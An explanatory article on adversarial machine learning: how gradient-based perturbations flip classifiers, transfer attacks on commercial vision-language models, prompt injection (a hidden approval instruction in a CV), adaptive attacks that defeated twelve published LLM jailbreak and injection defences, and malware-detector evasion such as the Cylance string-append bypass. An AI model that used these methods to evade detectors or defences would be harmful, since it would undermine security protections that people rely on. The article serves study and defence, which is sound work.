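# Adversarial examples as a test of AI systems and as a defence against malware that uses AI

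## Adversarial examples and the proposal to use them against malware

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model gives a wrong output, while the input's real content or function stays the same. In the standard example, someone changes every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to notice, and a program that had named the picture correctly now gives it another name. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the idea back to 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. The name dates from work on image recognition in 2013.

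Most work on adversarial examples treats them as a threat to useful systems, or as a way to find those systems' weaknesses before attackers do. But malicious software (malware) can also contain or query a trained model, and a defender might use adversarial examples against it. Judging that proposal requires an understanding of how the method works and what it needs.

### How a small change to every value flips the output

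A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. It receives each input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a grey picture. The classifier combines these with its own internal numbers, called weights, to produce a score for each category. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the result is. It is low when the classifier confidently gives the correct label and high when it confidently gives a wrong one. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. To determine which way to move each weight, the training program computes a gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.

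The same calculation works on the input. Hold the weights fixed, compute how the loss changes as each pixel changes, and the result is a map of which pixels to brighten and which to darken in order to make the model more wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to one line, the fast gradient sign method:

x* = x + ε·sign(∇x J(x, y))

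Here x is the original input, y its correct label and x* the adversarial example. J is the loss, and ∇x J is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function replaces each entry in the gradient with +1 or −1, according to its sign. Every pixel moves up or down by exactly ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed.

A small calculation shows why such small changes to a picture can be enough. A model might classify a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, by multiplying each of the 10,000 values by a weight and adding up the products. It labels the picture "browser icon" if the total is above zero and "something else" if it is below. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the picture scores 1.5. Each pixel with a positive weight is then lowered by 0.02, and each pixel with a negative weight is raised by 0.02, which is about five steps on the 255-step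 scale of an ordinary digital image. Each change takes only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 off the score, but 10,000 of them take off 2. The score falls to −0.5, and the model labels the picture "something else".

Random changes of the same size have little effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.02, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.02 (0.0002 times the square root of 10,000), a hundredth of the worst case. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000 and the same weights, the worst case would also be only 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general formula. If each of n inputs changes by ε and the weights have average size m, the score can move by ε·m·n, so the largest possible shift grows with n even when the change to each pixel stays the same.

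For a purely linear model like this one, the method is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At ε = 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable, the error rate rose to 99%. The method also worked on neural networks, which are not linear overall. One network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Training a network on digits with random noise added barely helped, since it still misread 86.2%. These figures are dated, as they come from small networks of 2014, but the formula is still in use.

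Goodfellow and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. That conclusion has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind it and found that a picture and its adversarial version do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum above gives a good intuition for how tiny changes add up, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features overlap, so an attacker can disturb one through the others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) presents evidence that superposition is at least one cause, while noting that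 no explanation is widely accepted. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still described the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

### Attacks with and without access to the model

The formula uses the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attack that relies on access to the model's internals is called a white-box attack. Few real attackers have this access. Testers study the white-box case mainly because it is the worst case, as Vassilev and colleagues point out.

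A black-box attack requires no access to the model's internals, and there are two common ways to mount one. If the attacker can send the model inputs and see its answers, they can use repeated queries to estimate which changes push the output in the wanted direction. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If the attacker cannot query the model, or cannot query it often enough, they can rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. The attacker builds or downloads a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and hopes the resulting example also fools the target.

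Altered pictures made to fool one model often fool others, including current commercial systems. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, made altered pictures with five openly available models and then showed them to commercial models that can describe images. Each altered picture had to make the model describe one particular other picture, which is harder than causing just any mistake. In August 2026 the attack succeeded in 66.7% of tests on average across five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with rates ranging from 55.7% to 81.2%. Each model was tested on 1,000 pairs of pictures. A language model judged the results and counted a success when the descriptions of the two pictures in a pair scored at least 0.5 for similarity, so the exact figures depend somewhat on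 that judge.

No pixel in those pictures changed by more than 16/255 of the full range, about 6%. Transfer rates depend heavily on this limit, ε, so a rate quoted without it means very little. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different attack on six commercial models and measured average success rates of 47.7% at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255.

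### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the counterpart of the adversarial example for language models. It is text placed in material that a model reads, which the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One applicant has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model may follow that instruction because it receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model marks one part as instructions and the other as data. David C thinks it is quite possible that developers will never fully fix this weakness.

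As with adversarial examples, somebody shapes an input so that a model does the wrong thing, but the comparison is otherwise loose. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the injected text need not be small, because it works through the model's ability to follow instructions and not through many tiny changes to a score. The text need not be hidden either. The applicant hid the sentence from the human recruiter, but the model would have read it just as well in plain black type. The sentence also adds something to the CV, whereas the altered icon is still a picture of the same icon.

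The allowance ε has no natural equivalent here either. Image researchers adopted one because, without it, swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog would count as an attack, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Position* (2025). Researchers working on language models almost always leave the range of possible inputs unbounded, which makes attacks and defences much harder to compare. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes conventional adversarial examples for audio, which push a classifier across a boundary, from injections, which have to steer an open-ended response. The maker of a conventional example also controls the whole recording, while the author of an injection controls only part of what the model receives. Results about one therefore need separate tests before they can be applied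 to the other.

### The proposal and its five premises

In computer security, the model under attack usually belongs to the defender. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (Li, 2024) covers malware detection, botnet detection, intrusion detection, user authentication and encrypted traffic analysis. In each area, the concern is that attackers will fool the defender's model.

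Yu, Tuttle and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Powered GUI Attack and Its Defensive Methods*, proposed using adversarial examples to defend against AI-integrated malware, meaning malicious software that depends on a trained model it carries or queries. They were particularly concerned with malware that looks at a victim's screen, recognises browser icons and clicks on them. They reasoned that defending against such software comes down to finding the weaknesses of AI systems, which adversarial examples exploit. They cited *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which altered the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots so that the bots' recognition models misread them. Yu and colleagues concluded of this technique that "it also fits to prevent the attack from the AI-based malware", then altered browser icons and measured how well a recognition model still found them.

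The inference is one sentence long and shows only that the malware's model probably has inputs that would fool it. A working defence depends on at least five further premises, and it fails if any of them is false.

1. The harm depends on a model's output. Some malware uses a model for convenience and can carry on without it. The prototype that Yu and colleagues built is partly of this kind: when it recognises no icon, it reaches its target web page by a route that needs no recognition at all.

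2. The defender controls part of what the model reads. The owner of a computer can redraw the icons on its screen, and the owner of a website can redraw its puzzles. If a model works only on material that the attacker supplies, for instance to write the text of a fraudulent email before anything reaches the victim, the defender has nothing to alter.

3. The defender can find an input that changes the output without access to the model. Yu and colleagues assume that both sides can share the same training data. Vassilev and colleagues would class that as a "gray-box" assumption, somewhere between white-box and black-box, and a malware author has little reason to grant it. The defender usually cannot send test queries to a model inside malware that has not yet arrived, which leaves transfer. Shi and colleagues also relied on transfer, and they add a condition: both models must have learned the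 same task. The defender therefore has to guess what the malware's model is for. Capturing a sample that carries its model would give white-box access, though only to that version. With a language model the defender can write an instruction in ordinary words and needs no gradient, but still has to guess what an unknown model will obey.

4. The changed output prevents the harm and spares legitimate users. A wrong answer can be as damaging as a right one, since malware that mistakes one browser for another still opens a browser. The altered input also sits in front of everyone else. Yu and colleagues required that people could still recognise the icons easily, which covers human users but not, say, an honest automation tool that finds icons by sight and would fail along with the malware.

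5. The attacker cannot cheaply undo the effect. The abstract of Yu and colleagues' paper itself calls the countermeasures "temporary". An altered icon stays on the screen for anyone to study, and the malware's author can switch models, filter the picture first, or train on altered icons with their correct labels (adversarial training). Filtering costs almost nothing. When Jia and colleagues passed their altered pictures through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, average success against six commercial models dropped from 85.5% to 60.5%, on 100 pairs of pictures per model. That is a real loss for the price of one standard operation, yet more than half the pictures still worked. Rando and colleagues describe robustness even to small perturbations as largely unsolved, and in this reversed setting the difficulty falls on the malware's author,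 who now has a model to protect.

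## What a successful adversarial example proves about a system

An adversarial example proves that one input, altered in one way, makes one model give a wrong output. People usually want to conclude more, such as that the whole system around the model is insecure, or that a defender has found a way to stop a piece of malware. How much more they can conclude depends on what counts as a vulnerability and how someone found the example.

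### When an adversarial example is a vulnerability

Security engineers define a vulnerability in terms of a security policy, a rule about what a system must not allow. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring and Householder, 2021) uses the definition from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that catalogues software flaws: "a set of conditions or behaviors that allows the violation" of an explicit or implied security policy. By this definition, an adversarial example is evidence of a vulnerability only if the wrong output breaks a policy. A program that sorts holiday photographs breaks no policy when it labels an altered picture of a dog as a cat, but a face-recognition lock does when a similar error lets a stranger in.

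In a March 2020 note, CERT/CC applied the term "vulnerability" to trained models. It placed the vulnerability "in the algorithm" and said that anyone who can influence the inputs of a classifier trained by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce the loss, can force the classifier to make mistakes. The note describes no particular product, lists no affected vendor and gives a severity score of 0. CERT/CC explained that the impact varies widely with the model's purpose and the system it belongs to.

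The note's formal statement, that a label can be changed within a distance "smaller than some arbitrary" ε, is probably too strong. It is false if it means any ε, however small. When a model's score varies continuously with its input, a small enough change cannot move an input that scores clearly on one side of the boundary to the other. Security depends on how large a change is needed and whether an attacker can make it.

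The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classes adversarial examples as integrity violations, in which an attacker deliberately interferes with a system to make its predictions serve the attacker's objective. The taxonomy does not cover ordinary inaccuracy, which includes errors under random noise. In the linear classifier from the previous section, random changes had only about a hundredth of the effect of chosen ones, so a noise test would find practically no errors. That result would be correct only for random noise.

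Models can also fail on unfamiliar data when nobody is trying to fool them. A model that learned from pictures of summer roads may fail on snow, and more varied training pictures usually help. The two kinds of error can overlap, because an attacker can choose an unfamiliar input on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial examples may come from inside or outside the range of data that the model learned from.

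A programmer can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines, which protects against every input that exploited them. A model has no such lines to correct, because its answer depends on all its weights together. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended combining adversarial training with ordinary layered security, and warned that the training makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee that all of them will fail.

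In March 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, which reported both kinds of flaw in Tesla's driver-assistance system. Conventional software flaws gave the team control of the steering, and stickers on the road surface of a closed course made the car change lanes. CERT/CC cites the sticker attack as an instance of the vulnerability it describes. Tesla replied that updates in 2017 and 2018 had already fixed the main conventional flaw. It announced no fix for the stickers, arguing that they were not a real-world concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. According to CERT/CC, researchers had achieved similar effects by January 2020 with projected images, some of them from drones.

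Tesla's argument was about the whole system, not just the model that the sticker test examined. If the driver is part of the system, a misread lane breaks the safety policy only when the driver also fails to react. This argument is legitimate, but it depends on drivers being attentive, and the sticker test did not measure how quickly a driver would take over.

### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

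A model's robustness at a given input is the size of the smallest change to that input that changes the model's label. We can calculate this exactly for the linear classifier, whose 10,000 pixel weights are each 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every pixel by ε in the worst direction lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × ε = 100ε, so a score of 1.5 reaches zero at ε = 1.5/100 = 0.015.

Testers can rarely do this calculation for real networks, so they search for adversarial examples instead. Suppose a tester does not know that the robustness is 0.015 and finds the adversarial example from the previous section, which changed each pixel by 0.02. The tester has proved that the robustness is at most 0.02, a bound that is a third above the true value. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on robustness, and an attack that succeeds with a smaller change lowers that bound.

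A failed search gives no bound. Random changes of 0.02 almost never fool this model, although a change of that size that does fool it exists. A search by gradient can also fail. Suppose the model's owner adds a final step that replaces the score with a 1 or 0. The output no longer responds to tiny changes in the pixels, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow. But the picture altered by 0.02 still gets the wrong label, because the final step has not moved the boundary. An attacker who suspects that such a step was added can compute the gradient of the underlying score instead, and the attack works again.

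Many early defences worked by masking gradients, often by accident. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed attacks for three types of masked gradient and got round seven of the nine defences they examined from one leading conference. The same mistake is still possible whenever someone reports that an attack failed without showing why.

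A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness by proving that no change up to a certain size alters the label. Suppose a verifier of the linear classifier has established only that no weight is larger than 0.015 in magnitude. The score cannot fall by more than 10,000 × 0.015 × ε = 150ε, which guarantees the label up to ε = 1.5/150 = 0.01. This guarantee is sound but cautious. Verification methods for real networks often lose precision in a similar way, by replacing a calculation that would take too long with a simpler bound. Since the attack succeeds at 0.02 and the certificate holds up to 0.01, the tester knows that the classifier's robustness lies between the two.

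The same reasoning gives bounds on a model's robustness over a whole test set. If an attack fools the model on 60 of 100 pictures and another 25 are certified robust, the model is robust on at least 25 and at most 40, and the remaining 15 are unknown. Papers that report only the attack often give the upper bound, 40%, as the model's robust accuracy.

Randomised smoothing, a widely used certification method, runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. Vassilev and colleagues explain that it typically certifies only some of the test inputs and reduces accuracy, while the computation required limits formal verification of the network. Any certificate also covers only the changes it was written for. For example, Carlini (2018) built a malware classifier in *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* that provably withstands attackers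 who add behaviour to a program, but the proof does not cover attackers who change existing behaviour.

### Searching systematically

Automated testing of models needs a way to detect wrong answers without having a person label every input. DeepXplore, which Pei, Cao and colleagues presented in 2017, compared several models trained for the same task. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong. The program used gradients to alter inputs so that the models would disagree, while also trying to activate neurons (the individual units of a network) that earlier tests had left inactive. It found thousands of errors in image classifiers, driving models and malware detectors. However, it misses inputs that fool all the models in the same way, because these produce no disagreement. Such inputs are common because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to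 another.

Pei and colleagues also proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates, as a measure of how thorough a set of tests is. They took the idea from ordinary software testing, where engineers count how many lines of code their tests have run. The analogy is weak because running a faulty line can expose the fault, but a single neuron has no correct behaviour to check. In 2020, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural test inputs.

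Croce and Hein (2020) standardised the search for worst-case inputs with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no manual tuning. Three use gradients, and the fourth uses random search, which helps to reveal defences that merely mask their gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported. A standard suite makes results comparable and exposes careless evaluations. But because the suite is fixed, a defence can withstand all four attacks and still fail against another.

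For that reason researchers also expect adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that got round 13 defences with such attacks. The work takes skill, though language models can now do some of it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can break published defences on their own. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the defences presented as simplified exercises but only 30% of those in their original research code. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% and 13%. Much stronger models have replaced both, so these figures are best read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

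### Twelve defences for language models

There is no agreed limit on how much an attacker may change a language model's input, so a tester can report only whether attacks succeed and how hard the attackers tried, not a distance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves get a model to produce what its developer forbids. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success close to zero, usually after trying a fixed list of known attacks.

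Nasr and colleagues tested defended models with a loop in which an attacker proposes an input, observes how the model responds, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next attempt. They implemented the loop in four ways: with gradients, with a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, with an evolutionary search, and with a competition among more than 500 people.

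| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Extra instructions or markers tell the model which text to trust | Above 95% for all three |
| Training (3) | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% for one, 100% for the other two |
| Filtering (4) | A separate model screens inputs or outputs | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
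| Secret knowledge (2) | A hidden check that the attacker supposedly does not know about | 95% for one; attackers bypassed the other in every case |

Attacks on one of the secret-knowledge defences succeeded more often when the attacker knew its design. The defence runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model attempts the same actions again, the defence flags the material the model read as containing an instruction. The automated search succeeded in 76% of tests when the attacker didn't know about this check, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

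These percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each paper's own test procedure and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. They also assumed that the attacker had ample computing power and, for the filters, could see the filter's confidence score. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. They conclude, by the same logic as upper bounds, that an evaluation can show that a defence is broken, but that a defence can at best survive a serious attempt to break it.

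The attackers in the study could try again after every failure, so these success rates may not apply to someone who wants to mislead malware.

### Defects or patterns in the data

An adversarial example may reveal a defect in one model or something about the data, and which it reveals affects how far the finding extends. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that adversarial examples reveal something about the data. On their account, pictures contain patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the label. A model trained for accuracy learns these patterns, and because they are fragile, a small perturbation can replace the pattern of one class with that of another.

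The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each picture slightly so that a trained network assigned it to the next class in the list, and then relabelled it as that class. To a person, every picture in the new training set had the wrong label. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got about 44% right, where guessing would give 10%. The visible content could only have misled the network, so it must have learned something useful from the perturbations.

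Nakkiran replied the same year in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a network trained on them in the same way learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result but answered that their thesis required only that some adversarial examples come from real patterns. They added that the failure of Nakkiran's examples to transfer supported the link between transfer and shared patterns. Li, Wang and colleagues raised a later objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They found that the fragile patterns are of little use to networks that learn without labels, so the patterns may be more like shortcuts that suit one style of training than general facts about the pictures.

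Both kinds of adversarial example evidently exist, and they have different practical consequences. An example that exploits a quirk of one network is little evidence about any other, and is useless against a model that the attacker cannot inspect or query. An example built on a pattern in the data will probably fool other models that learned from similar data. It is also harder to get rid of, because the pattern contributes to accuracy. According to Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, robust models give up weak but useful correlations and so make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

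### Whether real attackers work this way

Attackers may not use the weakness that an adversarial example reveals, even if it transfers to other models and is hard to fix. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that abundant evidence shows attackers using simple tactics against systems that contain trained models. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

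They then obtained data from a security company whose deployed detector recognises phishing pages, fake websites that collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify thousands of pages (9,000 according to the slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, 4,600 according to Vassilev and colleagues). Most were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign that they had computed an optimal perturbation. Fraud against face recognition looks similar. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 ID.me, an American identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. US prosecutors later described a man who got past it with wigs.

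The effort required probably explains much of this. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on knowledge of phishing alone. Searching by trial and error is also harder against deployed systems than in laboratory tests. Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has several layers, the first of which block attacks at scale, and it does not respond immediately, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change worked. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on image classifiers in commercial cloud services were less effective than research papers had reported.

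*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has full access to the detection model and knows at least 30% of a week's access log, or nearly 25,000 entries. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a physician would see about 140. Someone in the hospital with the assumed access could probably bypass the detector altogether. They object more broadly that research tests like this one isolate the model from passwords, monitoring and limits on queries, and then require a defence to succeed without them.

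The evidence for this side also has gaps. A successful evasion may never enter a database because the victim may not notice it, and an altered image comes with no record of how it was made. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by answering their own question about real attackers with "We cannot prove it (yet)". In 2026 *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited their finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Attackers may not need gradients to search methodically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out that they could try random changes and keep the best. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2026) demonstrated that adversarial examples work against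 current detectors of AI-made pictures under real-world conditions, but this doesn't establish that propagandists use them.

Raff and colleagues calculate how much accuracy is worth giving up for robustness. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on ordinary inputs, 1% of its inputs are adversarial, and all of those succeed. If every error costs the same, a fully robust replacement is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy (0.95 × 0.01). They conclude that most companies do not need one. But if an adversarial error costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the replacement could lose almost 9 points and still break even. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that in fraud the costs can differ by orders of magnitude.

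The finding that simple tricks work is mildly encouraging for the proposal to fool malware. A defender who cannot see inside the malware's model is in much the same position as the phishers, who used cropping and blurring to get pages past a commercial detector, or at least to leave it uncertain. But the phishers could put up thousands of pages and profit from the few that got through, while a defender may have only one screen or server to alter before the malware arrives.

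## Testing malware detectors with altered files that still run

The phishing pages that got past a commercial detector only had to convince a victim. Altered malware has to meet a stricter requirement, because it must still run and do the same damage. Many published attacks on malware detectors do not show that it can. Their success rates count lists of numbers that fooled a model, without establishing whether any working program could produce those numbers.

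### From a file to a score

Antivirus products traditionally relied on signatures, which are patterns taken from previously caught malware. Park and Yener (2020) point out in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* that signatures stop only known attacks. Developers added trained models because they can also score files that no analyst has examined.

In such a detector, a program called a parser opens the file and extracts features, which are properties that it can measure or check. It passes them to the model as a list of numbers, the model computes a score, and the product blocks the file if the score is above a threshold. Static features come from examining the file without running it, and include the permissions an app requests, web addresses in its code and short sequences of bytes. Dynamic features come from running the program, usually on an isolated machine,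 and recording what it does, such as which files it changes and which servers it contacts. Some models take the file's raw bytes as input instead of hand-picked features.

A lower threshold catches more malware but also blocks more legitimate software. Accuracy alone does not show this trade-off. DREBIN, a widely used collection of Android apps, contains 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones, so a program that called every app harmless would be right 95.7% of the time without catching any malware.

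### Feature space and problem space

The feature space of a model is the set of all the lists of numbers it could receive. The problem space is the set of real objects that such lists describe, in this case files. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains how the two are related and why the difference matters for software.

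An attacker can compute a new value for each pixel in a picture, save the result, and still have a picture. The bytes of a program also run from 0 to 255, but changing one can make an instruction invalid or pass a function the wrong value, so that the program crashes or does something else. A list of features also can't simply be converted back into a file, because many different files give the same list and some lists match no working file. An attacker who has calculated a list that fools the model still has to find a program that produces it, which researchers call the inverse feature-mapping problem.

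Park and Yener found that many proposed attacks change only the list of features and never produce an altered file. Changing the list is much easier, because gradients work on lists of numbers and collections such as DREBIN supply the features ready-made. A researcher can do the whole experiment without rebuilding or running any malware.

Pierazzi and colleagues name four constraints on altering a real file. The attacker must be able to make the change automatically. The file must keep its function, which in practice is checked with a set of tests because no general method can prove that two programs do the same thing. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must also survive clean-up that doesn't use machine learning, such as deleting unused code. A defender who redraws icons to mislead malware faces much the same constraints. The icon must still open the browser,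 the user must still recognise it, and the change must survive any filter the malware applies to the screen.

Meeting the constraints often changes other features of the file. Suppose a detector adds up a weight for every feature it finds and flags an app if the total is above zero. A malicious app scores 1.2, and its author finds two features of harmless apps with weights of −0.8 and −0.7. In feature space, adding both lowers the score to −0.3, and the app passes. But to add the second feature to a real app, the author has to include code that needs network access, and the permission for that has a weight of 0.4. The altered file scores 0.1, so the detector still flags it.

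Pierazzi and colleagues write the features of the finished file as x + δ + η, where x is the original features, δ the intended change and η the side effects. They prove that a working evasion can exist only if some permitted δ fools the model in feature space. Such a δ does not by itself guarantee a working evasion, but it does if the attacker can also set every feature to any permitted value without side effects, as someone editing pixels roughly can.

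A search may therefore find no adversarial example. *Phantomware* (2026) states formally that a detector may correctly flag every variant that preserves a program's function, in which case no adversarial example exists for that program. A detector that flagged all software would also have this property, so this robustness is useful only if false alarms stay rare.

### A feature-space attack on an Android classifier

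In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks on DREBIN. They represented each app as a list of 545,333 ones and zeros, which showed whether it had each possible permission, component, web address or other feature. An average app had 48 of these features. One of the best networks classified 98.35% of apps correctly, missing 9.7% of the malware and flagging 1.3% of the harmless apps.

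The attack was white-box. The fast gradient sign method changes every value by a small ε, but here a feature is either present or absent. Grosse and colleagues therefore used the gradient to find the absent feature that would push the score furthest towards "harmless", added it, recomputed the gradient and repeated, up to 20 times. They removed nothing and added only entries that belong in the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, reasoning that an extra declaration would not interfere with the app's code.

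After about 15 additions on average, 63% of the malware that this network had caught passed as harmless. For the other networks, the figure ranged from 35% to 84%. The networks were vulnerable because they gave a lot of weight to declarations that an attacker could add with almost no effort. When Grosse and colleagues trained a network on manifest features alone, the attack succeeded up to 99% of the time.

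Grosse and colleagues do not report building or running any of the altered apps, so the 63% was measured only on the apps' feature vectors. The changes would probably have been easy to make in real files, but also easy to undo. Pierazzi and colleagues note that a defender can detect permissions that an app declares but never uses, and remove them before the model classifies the app. This requires no change to the network. Grosse and colleagues tried retraining the network on adversarial examples, which helped only a little.

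### Altered files that run

Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, altered real Windows malware to evade a neural network that classifies files from their raw bytes. They trained the network themselves on 7,150 harmless and 10,866 malicious files, and it reached 97% accuracy on test files. They added a block of fewer than 1,000 bytes to parts of the malware that the computer never executes, using the network's gradients to choose the bytes. About 99% of the altered files passed as harmless. They also compared graphs of the programs' behaviour before and after the change and found them identical.

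The network's design helps to explain the result. At one stage the network keeps only the strongest responses along the whole file, and the chosen bytes produced stronger responses than the malicious code did. When the researchers copied a block of bytes made for one piece of malware into others, 75% of those also evaded the detector.

A product's owner could try to remove bytes that serve no purpose before scoring a file. Pierazzi and colleagues say that this would defeat a similar attack that added bytes to the end of a program. Kreuk and colleagues left black-box attacks and products with several kinds of detection to future work. The malicious files used to train their network lacked headers, the opening part that tells Windows how to load a program, and their paper does not mention removing the headers from the harmless files. If they stayed in, the network may have learned partly to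 recognise headers, which would have made it easier to fool than its accuracy suggests.

Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack to meet all four of their constraints. It copies pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, along with whatever each piece needs to fit, and ensures that the copied code never runs. They tested it on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, against the DREBIN detector and a hardened version that spreads its weights over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. Every altered app their tools produced got past both detectors, and most took less than 100 seconds to make.

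The hardened detector forced the attacker to add more features, but this made the altered apps look hardly more unusual. Measurements in feature space had made the hardening seem more useful than it was. Hardening also reduced the share of test-set malware that the detector caught before any attack from 90% to 69%.

This is much stronger evidence than a list of numbers, but the attackers knew everything about the detector. The 100% figure also excludes apps on which the tools crashed, and the altered apps were checked only for whether they installed and started on a simulated phone. A detector that runs the app and records what it does would notice little, if any, difference between the original and altered versions, because the copied code stays inactive.

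Checking that altered files still work remains a weak point of the field. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reports that many published attacks on Android detectors produce apps that no longer behave as intended, which inflates the attacks' reported success rates. Few of the attacks come with public code, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the tests.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 Ashkenazy and Zini, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, showed that a product already on sale had the same kind of weakness. BlackBerry's CylancePROTECT used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. In a project that took about a week, the researchers worked out which features the model relied on and found that it gave great weight to certain strings of text. They appended a list of such strings to known malware without changing the rest of each file. The method worked on all of the top ten malware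 programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a sample of 384, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

The two had not warned the company, because they did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon disagreed and published a note on it, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). That seems right under the center's definition, since an antivirus product that lets known malware through violates its own security policy. The note gives the reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's figure from internal tests as 50%, and says an attacker would need little effort either way.

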